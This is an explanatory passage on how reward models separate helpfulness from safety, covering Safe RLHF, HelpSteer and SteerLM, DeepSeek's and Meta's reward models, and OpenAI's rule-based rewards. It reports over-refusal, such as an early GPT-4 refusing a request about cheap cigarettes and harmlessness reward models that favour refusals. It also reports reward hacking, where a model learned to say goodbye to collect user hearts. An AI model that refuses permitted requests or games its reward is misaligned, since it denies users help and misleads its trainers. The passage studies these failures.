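new λ = λ · exp( α · λ · (average cost − limit) )

Here α controls how fast λ changes. In the third round, λ started at 1, α was 0.04 and the limit was −3. If the average cost were −1, which is 2 above the limit, λ would rise to e^0.08, or about 1.08, and harm would count for more in the next step. If the average cost were −5, λ would fall to about 0.92 and training would put more weight on helpfulness.

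Developers who use Safe RLHF choose how much harm to allow on average, and the algorithm adjusts how heavily to penalise it during training. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty weights. Very high and very low weights improved either helpfulness or safety at the expense of the other, and even moderate weights did less well than the adjustable one.

A limit on average harm can still allow a few harmful responses if many very safe ones offset them. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* also makes this objection, and later researchers have tried to strengthen the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) keeps the separate reward and cost models but requires a guarantee that the limit holds with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between helpfulness and safety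 while the language model is writing a response, without changing its weights. In continuing theoretical work, *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the original problem to interactions without a fixed length and proves that its two algorithms converge.

### What changed when raters judged harm separately

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model that gave harmful responses to 53.08% of their test prompts. After three rounds of Safe RLHF, the figure was 2.45%. Human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. Its helpfulness rating rose by about 364 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons with the original. Its harmlessness rating rose by about 238 points, which corresponds to winning about 80%.

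These are large improvements, but they don't isolate the effect of splitting the labels. The researchers also added new attack prompts from the second round onwards, and almost any safety training would have improved on Alpaca-7B. In a better test, raters gave a single overall preference for responses from the first round, and the researchers then trained a model in the conventional way.

Raters agreed with one another on 69.00% of helpfulness preferences and 66.53% of safety preferences when they judged the two separately, but on 61.65% of overall preferences. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels and less than 80% of the overall ones. As with Sparrow's specific rules, raters agreed more when the question was narrower, and here that was true of helpfulness as well as safety.

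The model trained on overall preferences became notably more helpful and also less harmful, though its harmfulness fell by much less than the Safe RLHF model's. Sparrow had become more harmful after training on preferences alone, perhaps because many of its raters didn't know the rules. When Dai and colleagues collected overall preferences, they changed only the form of the label, so their raters were still trained in what counts as harm. The contrast with Sparrow is consistent with the idea that overall preferences reflect a norm more when raters have learned it, but the two projects differ in too many ways to settle the matter. Within Safe RLHF, the training method changed along with the labels, so some of the gain in safety may come from the limit on cost.

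Another experiment replaced the cost model with a plain safety classifier, as Sparrow had done with its rule model, and harmlessness improved much less. This is possibly because a yes-or-no label doesn't show which of two harmful responses is closer to being acceptable, as a ranking does. A norm judgment may therefore be easier to learn but not enough to train on by itself.

The same research group later published a larger dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), which expanded the 14 categories to 19, added three levels of severity, and contains 166,800 preference judgments. Some are separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness and others combine the two, so researchers can compare both kinds of label.

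### Whether the scores need separate models

Meta split its reward model because it suspected that a single model would learn poorly from conflicting labels. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) tested this in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, some on the helpfulness data, some on the harmlessness data and some on both.

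The mixed models often did worse than the specialised ones. On test items that at least one specialised model got right, the mixed models were right about 62% of the time for harmlessness tasks and 57% for helpfulness tasks. Some shortfall is inevitable, because when two models guess on hard items, one of them will often be right by luck. But there was also evidence that the two objectives conflicted inside the networks. Nearly half of the neurons most active for one objective were also among the most active for the other. Tanwar and Atanasova copied the activity of these shared neurons from specialised models into a mixed one. Activity from a helpfulness model moved the mixed model's scores in one direction, and activity from a harmlessness model moved them in the opposite direction.

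Larger models may reduce the problem. The models here came from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, which are tiny by current standards, and Bai and colleagues had found that larger reward models performed much better on mixed data.

The specialised harmlessness models favoured refusals too broadly. They preferred the refusal about 99% of the time when a request deserved one, but preferred a proper answer only about 6% of the time when a request merely sounded dangerous. A language model trained on such a score alone would learn to refuse almost anything that looked risky. Preventing this requires either a helpfulness score as a counterweight or a safety model trained to recognise when an answer is fine, which is a reason to include some helpfulness data in the safety model, as Meta did.

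*Pragma-VL* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, takes a middle course by using a single network with two outputs, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The outputs share what the network learns but remain separate numbers. The paper trains them on both comparisons and absolute scores.

### Two-model systems since 2025

The Chinese developer DeepSeek used separate reward models for *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a model built mainly for reasoning. Programs could check its answers to mathematics and coding problems, but answers to general requests needed another kind of score.

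DeepSeek trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier language model, DeepSeek-V3, labelled the pairs by judging each one four times with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear average difference. DeepSeek trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses individually labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, while the safety model also scored the reasoning that came before it.

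DeepSeek keeps the two kinds of judgment completely separate. Helpfulness judgments express a preference between two responses, while safety judgments apply a norm to a single response. DeepSeek's rule for combining the scores is also simpler than Meta's. Each request belongs to either the helpfulness dataset or the safety dataset, and the response receives only the corresponding score. The safety model therefore doesn't affect the reward for an unsafe response to a request in the helpfulness dataset. DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead the language model to exploit flaws in the reward models.

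In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Meta kept separate models for helpfulness and safety and added a third that predicted whether a user would react to a response with a heart. It added the third because raters follow guidelines, and their judgments "may not reflect the priorities of everyday users". The weights were 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety and up to 0.3 for hearts.

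With the highest weight, hearts became 28% more common in a live test, but the helpfulness score fell by 16%. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the language model learned to exploit this by saying goodbye even when users weren't ending the conversation. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

The heart model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. Removing unsafe examples from its training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety model to compensate. The heart score generally rose with helpfulness and fell with safety. Users who leave hearts haven't read any guidelines, and they seem to have little appreciation for justified refusals. Trained raters therefore probably approve of refusals at least partly because of their guidelines. But a missing heart is weak evidence of what a user thought, because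 only about 0.1% of messages receive one, mostly in emotional or personal conversations, and a user can accept that a refusal was right without wanting to reward it.

*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a reward model that takes a written safety policy as part of its input, so developers can make the policy stricter or looser without training a new reward model. Sparrow's rule model similarly took a rule as input, but it returned a verdict instead of a graded score.

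The trade-off between refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones remains. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a separate safety judge that scores responses to both kinds of request. Safety tasks made up a fixed 5% of the data for this stage of reinforcement learning, during which refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3% and compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. A later training stage then reduced refusal by 4.4% and raised compliance by 9.9%. If these changes compound, refusal ended about 3.5% above its starting level and compliance about 1.6% below.

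## HelpSteer: rating correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets contain separate ratings for each response's correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, as well as its overall helpfulness. NVIDIA collected these ratings because a preference label doesn't record why a response won, so a reward model can learn to favor responses for a bad reason, such as length.

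### Five scales from 0 to 4

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HELPSTEER*, describe the first dataset, for which about 200 raters in the United States scored 37,120 responses. They scored each response by itself, without comparing it to others. The guidelines describe every level of every scale, and the two ends look like this:

| Attribute | 0 | 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | "not useful or helpful at all" | "extremely helpful" |
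| Correctness | "completely incorrect" | "completely correct and accurate", with nothing necessary missing |
| Coherence | "completely incomprehensible" | "perfectly clear and self-consistent" |
| Complexity | children can understand it | only an expert could have written it |
| Verbosity | "short, to the point" | "particularly lengthy, wordy" |

To be rated correct in HelpSteer, a response has to complete the user's task as well as be true. In an example from the guidelines, the user pastes a passage about blue light and asks for a two-sentence summary, and one response copies the passage's first sentence. The response scores 1 for correctness, 0 for helpfulness and 4 for coherence, even though the sentence is as true as it was in the passage.

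The second dataset paper, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), used 10,681 prompts with two responses each, and at least three raters scored every response. Their agreement was at first only about 0.47 for helpfulness and correctness, and 0.17 for coherence, on a scale like the one for Sparrow's raters, where 0 is chance. NVIDIA and its contractor clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable raters and threw out about half of the ratings. Final agreement was 0.79 for helpfulness and correctness, 0.55 for verbosity, and 0.43 for coherence and complexity.

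Raters agreed less about how wordy a response was than about how helpful it was, which is a little surprising. NVIDIA's filtering favoured agreement on helpfulness, but the gap already existed in the first batch, where agreement on verbosity was 0.34.

### From ratings to a reward

NVIDIA's reward model is a language model with an extra layer that outputs five numbers, one for each attribute. It learns by regression, which means that training shrinks the squared difference between its predictions and the raters' scores:

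loss = average over the five attributes of (predicted rating − actual rating)²

Suppose raters gave a response 4, 4, 4, 1 and 2, in the order of the table, and the model predicts 3, 4, 4, 2 and 2. The model is one point too low on helpfulness and one point too high on complexity, so the loss is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 0.4. Both errors count equally, because the loss doesn't depend on which ratings are desirable.

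A predicted rating means the same thing for every prompt, so a 3 for helpfulness always means "mostly helpful". A score from a model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss has no such fixed meaning. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a Bradley–Terry model whose scores on one benchmark ran from −33.5 to about 2.7, and those scores are only useful for comparing responses to the same prompt.

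Reinforcement learning needs a single number, so for HelpSteer2 NVIDIA added up three of the predictions:

reward = 0.65 · helpfulness + 0.8 · correctness + 0.45 · coherence

A response with ratings of 3, 2 and 4 gets 5.35 out of a possible 7.6. The researchers chose the weights that best separated good responses from bad ones on RewardBench, a public set of response pairs. After reinforcement learning with this reward, the language model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 0.60 to 0.56, even though correctness had the largest weight. NVIDIA suspects the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, the format TruthfulQA uses.

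### SteerLM: asking for the ratings

The ratings also allow a different kind of training, called SteerLM, in which the language model doesn't chase a reward at all. It has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict attribute ratings from the raters' scores.
2. Use that model to label a collection of existing prompts and responses.
3. Fine-tune a language model on the collection, with each response's ratings included in the input. The model learns what a response with those ratings looks like.
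4. Sample new responses from the tuned model and train on them as well. (NVIDIA skipped this step for HelpSteer because it gained little.)

The user then supplies the desired ratings along with the prompt. NVIDIA asked for 4 on all five attributes, and its 70-billion-parameter model scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that GPT-4 grades. A version trained by ordinary RLHF on Anthropic's data scored 7.21 and needed nearly five times as much compute.

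Turning up the verbosity setting lengthened the average response from 422 to 1,125 characters. The complexity setting had a much weaker effect, raising the reading level only from US school grade 8.5 to 9.1.

Nothing in the original method makes the model's responses actually have the ratings it was given. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA tried to fix this with Bayes' rule:

P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) · P(y | x)

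Here a is the set of requested ratings, x is the prompt and y is the response. P(y | x) is the probability that an ordinary fine-tuned model writes y, and P(a | x, y) is the reward model's estimate of the probability that y deserves those ratings. The best responses are therefore those that a language model would plausibly write and that match the requested ratings. SteerLM 2.0 samples ten responses to each prompt and trains the language model towards this distribution. Two rounds raised the MT Bench score slightly, from 8.17 to 8.28, with a newer version of GPT-4 as the judge.

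### What the overall rating follows

Because the same responses have both kinds of rating, it is possible to check which attributes go with overall helpfulness. These are the correlations:

| Attribute | HelpSteer (2023) | HelpSteer2 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

A correlation of 1 means two ratings rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one rating that the other can account for. In HelpSteer2, that share is 89% for correctness and less than 1% for verbosity.

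For the first dataset, Wang and colleagues report that the four attributes together account for 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness alone accounts for 72.7% (the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness), so the other three attributes add only about 0.3 percentage points.

Raters who are asked how helpful a response is may mostly judge whether it is correct. If so, the "overall" rating is much closer to a norm judgment than its name suggests. But the numbers might also come from a halo effect, in which a general impression colours the judgment of particular qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920, after noticing that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence and character seemed too similar to be credible. A rater who likes a response might give it 4 for correctness without checking the facts.

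A strong halo effect should raise coherence's correlation with helpfulness as well as correctness's, but from HelpSteer to HelpSteer2 the correlation rose for correctness and fell for coherence. This is only weak evidence against a halo effect, because nearly all HelpSteer2 responses were coherent (the average was 3.64 out of 4) and ratings that vary so little can't correlate strongly with anything. The low correlations for complexity and verbosity aren't good evidence against it either, since a rater who likes a response has no reason to rate it as wordier than it is.

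The filtering of HelpSteer2 is more informative. In the last step, NVIDIA removed the roughly 10% of samples whose helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. This naturally raised agreement on helpfulness, by 0.085, but it also raised agreement on correctness by 0.078, on coherence by 0.041, and on complexity and verbosity by about 0.01 each. So when raters disagreed about how helpful a response was, they usually also disagreed about whether it was correct. A halo effect could explain some of this, but it would be odd for a rater's general impression to affect correctness about twice as much as coherence.

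Raters' own explanations support the same conclusion. After rating the two HelpSteer2 responses to a prompt, they chose the better one and justified their choice. A language model classified 61% of the justifications as discussing correctness or completeness, 30% coherence, 24% verbosity and 8% complexity. Only 6% mentioned things like friendliness or humour. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their guidance kept raters focused on substance. It may be, but raters who preferred a response for its friendliness or humour, and knew those weren't supposed to count, could easily have given another reason.

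Part of the correlation comes from the scales themselves, since the helpfulness and correctness scales both measure whether the response did what the user wanted. The two ratings would tend to match even without a halo effect, but they aren't interchangeable. When NVIDIA trained SteerLM without the helpfulness ratings, its TruthfulQA score rose slightly, from 0.561 to 0.575, while its MT Bench score fell from 7.54 to 7.17. Leaving out correctness instead lowered MT Bench to 6.92, the biggest drop from removing any one attribute.

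The overall helpfulness rating seems to reflect whether a response is accurate, complete and on task, plus a halo effect of unknown size, in which raters let one judgment influence another. To measure that effect, some raters could score only correctness and others only helpfulness. If the correlation between the two scores then fell by more than ordinary disagreement between raters could explain, the excess would be due to the halo effect.

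Even if raters judged only by correctness, that standard might not have been their own. In its guidelines for the comparisons, NVIDIA told them to put instruction following first, then factual correctness, then formatting and clarity.

### Attributes with a right direction and attributes without one

Correctness and coherence are normative attributes, meaning that a higher rating is better. Verbosity and complexity are descriptive. A verbosity rating of 4 means that a response is long for what the user asked, which may be a fault or what the reader wanted, so whether a high rating is good depends on the target someone sets.

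NVIDIA had to choose a target or weight for verbosity several times, and it chose differently each time. With the first dataset, it set SteerLM's target verbosity to 4. With HelpSteer2, whose responses were about three times as long, it got better results with a target of 2. When it tested a reward model on RewardBench, it gave verbosity a weight of −0.4 and complexity a weight of +0.55, because a search had found that those weights scored best. In the reward for reinforcement learning, it gave both a weight of zero. The verbosity scale hardly changed during this time, but the number a developer picked determined whether a long response was something to aim for, avoid or ignore.

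*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reproduces in full the guidelines for a third dataset. The guidelines state that verbosity and complexity should usually have no direct effect on which response a rater prefers. Raters should mark a response down for coherence if it is padded with irrelevant detail, and for correctness if it is too short to include something important. If two responses are otherwise tied, raters should slightly prefer the shorter one.

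Rating a response's attributes is therefore different from checking whether it complies with norms. A developer can measure verbosity accurately and still have no rule about length. Even for correctness, someone has to decide whether a rating of 3 ("mostly accurate") is good enough. A rater who ticks the guidelines' box for "contains incorrect information" comes closer to judging whether the response breaks a norm.

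### Other ways to divide up quality

In Fine-Grained RLHF, a 2023 method by Zeqiu Wu and colleagues, raters marked where each error occurred in a long answer and what kind it was. Separate reward models then scored relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, the first two piece by piece. Training could therefore penalise one false sentence without marking down the true ones around it, which isn't possible with a single correctness rating for the whole response.

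UltraFeedback, also from 2023, replaced the human raters with GPT-4. GPT-4 rated four responses to each of 64,000 prompts for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a short reason for each rating. This is much cheaper than hiring people, but the ratings include GPT-4's mistakes. Other researchers later turned the separate ratings into ordinary preference labels. They averaged each response's four ratings, labeled the response with the highest average "chosen" and picked one of the rest at random as "rejected".

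ArmoRM (2024) predicts ratings for many attributes, including HelpSteer's, and uses a small additional network to set the weight of each rating based on the prompt. Correctness can then count more for a maths problem than for a poem, whereas HelpSteer2's weights are the same for both. However, the network learns the weights from preference labels, so nobody has to state how much correctness should count. ArmoRM scored 90.8% on RewardBench with 8 billion parameters, compared with 88.8% for the 70-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2. The two models also had different training data, so the prompt-dependent weights may not explain the higher score.

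### Back to overall preference, then to yes-or-no principles

NVIDIA soon found that it could do without most of the attributes. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a model trained by regression on helpfulness alone scored 93.0% on RewardBench, while one trained on all five attributes scored 92.4%, even though the researchers had tuned its weights on RewardBench itself. This isn't surprising, because helpfulness and correctness ratings correlate closely. The helpfulness rating already contained most of the useful information, and using it alone didn't require choosing weights.

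Preference labels did add something. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, raters still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. The best model, at 94.1%, started from the helpfulness ratings and then trained on preferences with this loss:

loss = −m · log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

Here m is 1, 2 or 3, depending on how strongly raters preferred the chosen response. Meta had used this strength as a margin inside the formula. For a strongly preferred response that was already one point ahead, Meta's large margin gave a loss of 2.13, while multiplying by 3 gives 0.94. NVIDIA's version adjusts the model less on pairs it already ranks correctly, and more on pairs it gets badly wrong.

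For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA trained its reward models on overall preferences, using some 40,000 comparisons, and the bias toward longer responses returned. On the RM-Bench benchmark, the model trained on the general, science and coding data picked the better of two concise responses 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the worse response was a longer version. The guidelines had told raters not to count length in most cases. The accuracy of a model trained on the multilingual data fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%, so preference labels don't always cause such a strong bias, but telling raters to ignore length doesn't prevent it.

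*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) returns to separate judgments, but takes them from the paragraph of feedback that HelpSteer3's raters had also written on each response. A language model extracted principles from these paragraphs, each with a yes-or-no answer, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no", and had to quote the words that supported each one. NVIDIA kept a principle only if the response's other raters had raised a similar point, which cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, with 1,414 distinct wordings. When three volunteers checked a sample, their majority verdict matched the extracted answer 88.9% of the time.

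The researchers dropped the five-point scale because people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4. They also dropped "helpfulness" as a principle because it is an overall judgment of the response. The resulting reward model takes a principle as part of its input, as Sparrow's rule model took a rule. It scored 86.2% on RM-Bench and outperformed Bradley–Terry models trained on comparable data.

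Changing from scales to principles also turns some descriptions into standards. No score on a verbosity scale is inherently better than another, but asking whether a response is concise makes brevity a goal. Someone still has to decide whether brevity matters for a particular request, as developers do when they write criteria for each prompt.

Discarding "helpfulness" may not have removed the halo effect. HelpSteer3's guidelines required every paragraph of feedback to open with a statement of how helpful the response was, so raters gave their overall verdict before discussing anything specific. It is safer to ask for one attribute at a time. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) does this, using a language model to grade 960 responses for coherence alone. The grader was told to disregard accuracy, helpfulness, politeness and morality, and not to treat a refusal as incoherent.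 It also receives no earlier scores, so it can't match its coherence rating to them, though it might still rate a well-informed answer as more coherent than an ignorant one.

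## OpenAI's rule-based rewards

OpenAI has had a language model apply written rules to responses since it trained GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 still sometimes gave advice on committing crimes and sometimes refused harmless requests after ordinary feedback training. When a user asked an early version where to find cheap cigarettes, it declined to help with "illegal or harmful products". Such faults can arise when the instructions to raters are too vague, according to the report.

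### A multiple-choice test for refusals

OpenAI's remedy was a grader it called a rule-based reward model. This was GPT-4 itself, with written instructions and no further training. Given a response, with or without the user's prompt, it sorted the response into one of several categories. In a simple version, these were a refusal in the desired style, an evasive or rambling refusal, a response with disallowed content, and a safe response that didn't refuse. OpenAI then rewarded GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and for answering prompts known to be safe.

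A fuller version has 18 options. Before choosing one, the grader answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the message is a refusal, whether it gives reasons, and whether it contains harmful content. Option A is for a message that contains only an apology starting with "I" and a statement that the assistant can't comply. The message must not mention safety, laws or policies, or use the word "we". Raters who only pick the response they prefer are unlikely to care whether it uses "we".

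OpenAI also had its models rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones that looked as similar as possible, and used the grader to make sure GPT-4 didn't refuse them.

The grader's signal sometimes conflicted with the score from the ordinary reward model (RM). OpenAI rewrote some of the RM's training data and chose weights for the grader "to overcome undesired preferences of the RM". Calling a learned preference undesired requires a separate standard, which here was OpenAI's policy.

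GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for disallowed content, and it followed OpenAI's policies on sensitive requests, such as medical questions, 29% more often. OpenAI had also changed several other things, so these figures don't measure the grader's contribution.

### From a policy to yes-or-no statements

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a more systematic version of the method and test it against human labels. They start from two documents. The content policy sorts requests by topic and defines which ones are unsafe. The behaviour policy sets out how the assistant should respond to each kind. The simplified policies in the paper cover erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and they allow three types of response:

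- A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the assistant can't comply, with nothing added.
- A soft refusal, for conversations about self-harm, acknowledges the user's emotional state and gently encourages them to seek help, but doesn't provide methods.
- Compliance is a full answer. It is the right response to ordinary requests and also to many that only touch on a dangerous subject, such as a request to classify a hateful passage.

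Anthropic's Constitutional AI had already used a language model's judgments for training, but Mu and colleagues object that its general principles leave the model "a large amount of discretion" over what counts as harmful. They observed that language models were more accurate when answering one narrow question than when rating a response against a long policy. They therefore broke the policies into 21 propositions, yes-or-no statements about a response. The table shows how the rules treat some of them.

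| Proposition | Hard refusal | Soft refusal | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a short apology | required | no rule | no rule |
| States inability to comply | required | desired | no rule |
| Encourages professional help | undesired | required | no rule |
| Criticises the user's request or values | unacceptable | unacceptable | no rule |
| Gives a complete and accurate answer | unacceptable | no rule | desired |
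| Contains disallowed content | disallowed | disallowed | disallowed |

The same fact can count for or against a response. Advice to see a professional is a flaw in a hard refusal but is required in a soft one. For most propositions, the grader therefore only describes the response, and the rules determine whether each fact counts for or against it. Balagopalan and colleagues had warned about using models trained on factual labels to make normative judgments. OpenAI avoids part of that problem because people write the rules that link facts to judgments. But the grader still has to apply the policy when deciding whether content is disallowed, and it needs some discretion to decide whether a sentence criticises the user.

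Ranking rules sort the responses into five classes: ideal, acceptable but with style flaws, unacceptable, illogical, and containing disallowed content. An ideal response has all the desired features and none of the undesired ones.

### One request, from policy to reward

One prompt in the paper is "How to create a bomb". The content policy classes this as a request for criminal advice, and the behaviour policy requires a hard refusal. Suppose the language model being trained produces three responses. One is a short apology and refusal, another refuses but adds a lecture about people's safety, and the third gives instructions.

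For each proposition, the grader reads the prompt, the response, a description of the policy and a few examples, then outputs "yes" or "no". OpenAI uses the probability of "yes" rather than the word itself. It then calculates how likely the response is to belong to each class by multiplying the relevant probabilities and rescaling the products to add up to 1. If the grader gives the short refusal 0.98 for containing an apology, 0.99 for stating inability and 0.97 for adding nothing else, the product is 0.94.

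These probabilities are the method's features. For a hard refusal there are 20, one for each of 15 propositions and one for each class. The total reward is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_Nφ_N(x, y)

Here x and y are again the prompt and the response, r is the score from a helpful-only reward model, each φ is a feature and each w is its weight. The helpful-only reward model was trained on comparisons of helpfulness that included no unsafe requests. When Mu and colleagues plotted its scores for responses to prompts that deserved a hard refusal, the scores for perfect refusals, bad refusals and disallowed content all overlapped.

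This table shows how the rules change the order, using just three features with weights of 2 for "ideal", −1 for "unacceptable" and −3 for "disallowed". The weights and the other numbers in the table are invented.

| Response | Helpful-only score | Ideal | Unacceptable | Disallowed | Rule-based score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusal | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 1.85 | 2.35 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.85 | 0.15 |
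| Instructions | 2.0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | −2.90 | −0.90 |

The helpful-only model ranks the instructions highest, and the total puts them last.

OpenAI doesn't choose the weights by hand. A language model writes four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a prompt that deserves a hard refusal, it writes one ideal refusal, two with randomly chosen faults and one with the disallowed content. The rules determine how these responses rank, and OpenAI fits the weights by minimising a hinge loss:

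loss = average over pairs of max( 0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better) )

A pair adds nothing to the loss once the better response leads by at least 1. With the helpful-only scores alone, the three pairs in the example have losses of 1.5, 2.5 and 2.0, which average 2.0. With the total rewards, every lead is larger than 1 and the loss is zero, so fitting doesn't make the weights any bigger. The Bradley–Terry loss never quite reaches zero, so minimizing it would keep widening the gaps. OpenAI explains in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it wants the rules to be strong enough to enforce its safety preferences but no stronger, so that the ordinary reward model can still guide things like writing style.

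With so few weights, the fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category are enough. No rater compares any responses in this process. People contribute labels at only one point, when researchers mark which propositions are true of 518 responses so that they can test and improve the grader's prompts. Of these responses, 268 were for requests that deserved an answer, 132 for hard refusals and 118 for soft ones. (Raters' preferences still enter through the helpful-only reward model.)

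An automatic classifier first decides which type of response each prompt should get. Its choice matched the human labels 85% of the time when it chose compliance, 90% when it chose a hard refusal and 96% when it chose a soft refusal. If the classifier is wrong, the reward will be based on the wrong rules, even if the grader describes the response perfectly.

### How large the grader has to be

Mu and colleagues tried graders of four sizes. The largest was comparable in size to GPT-4, and the others took roughly 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.001% as much computing power to train. These are the percentages of correct answers on the 518 labelled responses:

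| Proposition | Extra small | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all propositions | 43.8 | 68.1 | 74.8 | 93.6 |
| States inability to comply | 5.6 | 94.4 | 29.1 | 98.3 |
| Contains an apology | 38.5 | 60.9 | 66.9 | 90.9 |
| Criticises the user | 77.2 | 87.3 | 87.2 | 91.2 |
| Gives a complete and accurate answer | 37.0 | 61.8 | 64.6 | 82.9 |

The smallest grader was less accurate than a coin toss. It was right about insults only 2% of the time and about threats 3% of the time, as one would expect if it answered "yes" to nearly everything. The largest was least accurate on whether an answer was complete and accurate, the proposition closest to a judgment of overall quality. But it did about as well on criticism of the user as on apologies, so it isn't simply better at plain facts. The researchers had used these labelled responses to improve the prompts, so accuracy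 on new responses could be somewhat lower.

Even a poor grader can produce a fairly good ranking of refusals, possibly because the fitted weights can make use of a grader that is consistently wrong. With the smallest grader, the total reward put a worse response above the ideal one in only 5% of comparisons for hard refusals, but in 33% for prompts that should be answered. With the largest grader, these error rates were 0.3% and 1.5%. Language models trained with larger graders refused fewer safe requests, while their safety stayed about the same.

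### Fewer refusals, slightly less safety

The main experiment compared three large language models. The first was trained only on helpfulness data. The second was also trained on safety labels from raters who knew the policies and had labelled similar prompts for months. The third used rule-based rewards and also learned to imitate the ideal responses OpenAI had generated for fitting the weights. Researchers on the team then judged the responses without knowing which model had written them. By their count, 283 of the prompts called for an answer and 70 for a hard refusal.

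| Training | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 combines the two percentages, a and b, as 2ab / (a + b), which is high only when both are high. The model trained with rule-based rewards had the best F1 score. It gave some unsafe responses, while the model trained on human labels gave none, but it refused far fewer requests that it should have answered.

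F1 gives unsafe responses and over-refusals equal weight, so the model with no safety training beats the one trained with human safety labels. Few developers would accept that ranking for bomb-making instructions. In a weighted sum of the two failure rates, the rule-based model and the human-label model tie when one unsafe response counts as much as about four and a half over-refusals. If it counts for more, the human-label model does better. In OpenAI's automated evaluation, where 6% of the rule-based model's responses were unsafe compared with 1% of the human-label model's, the break-even point is only about two over-refusals.

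The automated evaluation has a further weakness because it uses the same propositions as the reward. If the grader doesn't recognise some type of harmful advice, training won't penalise that advice and the evaluation won't count it. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that the errors may be correlated. They used different prompts for training and testing, and replaced the fitted weights with simple yes-or-no thresholds, but neither change would make the grader recognise harmful advice that it misses.

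In tests with independent tools, the rule-based model again refused fewer harmless prompts than the human-label model but gave more unsafe responses. The researchers took 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and checked the responses with Llama Guard 2, Meta's safety classifier. It classified as safe 95.2% of the rule-based model's responses, 98.8% of the human-label model's and 85.7% of the helpful-only model's. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous ("How can I kill a Python process?"), the rule-based model answered 99.5% and the human-label model 95.5%, a much smaller gap than in the main evaluation.

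OpenAI's claim that rule-based rewards need less human data is well supported. A medium-sized model given only 518 human-labelled responses had an F1 score of 81.5 in the automated evaluation, compared with 94.1 for rule-based rewards. The two cases had different raters, so the comparison is rough. Rules could also correct a reward model that had already learned to be too cautious. Adding them to the reward model trained on human safety labels cut over-refusals by about 16 percentage points.

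Leaving out the helpful-only score for safety-related prompts made over-refusal slightly worse, so the rules worked better when combined with a preference score. Reinforcement learning also made the helpful-only model safer than its starting point, even though its data contained nothing about safety, whereas Sparrow had broken more rules after training on preferences alone. Mu and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness data encouraged politeness, which may go along with safety. If so, raters conveyed a little of the safety norm without being asked to.

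### How the human labels went wrong

In one experiment, raters ranked responses to users who had mentioned self-harm. Some favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country. Mu and colleagues attribute this to underspecified instructions, which left raters to rely on "personal biases".

That name seems harsh. The raters probably believed that a person in danger should be told where to get help, and gave the only number they knew. Where OpenAI's norms didn't cover the case, they applied one of their own, and a reward model would learn it along with OpenAI's.

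Under the rules in the 2024 paper, a soft refusal should instead encourage the user to seek help without listing resources. A grader can apply that rule in every conversation, which is a real gain in consistency. But the rule leaves out something the raters had noticed, that a hotline number would be useful to some Americans.

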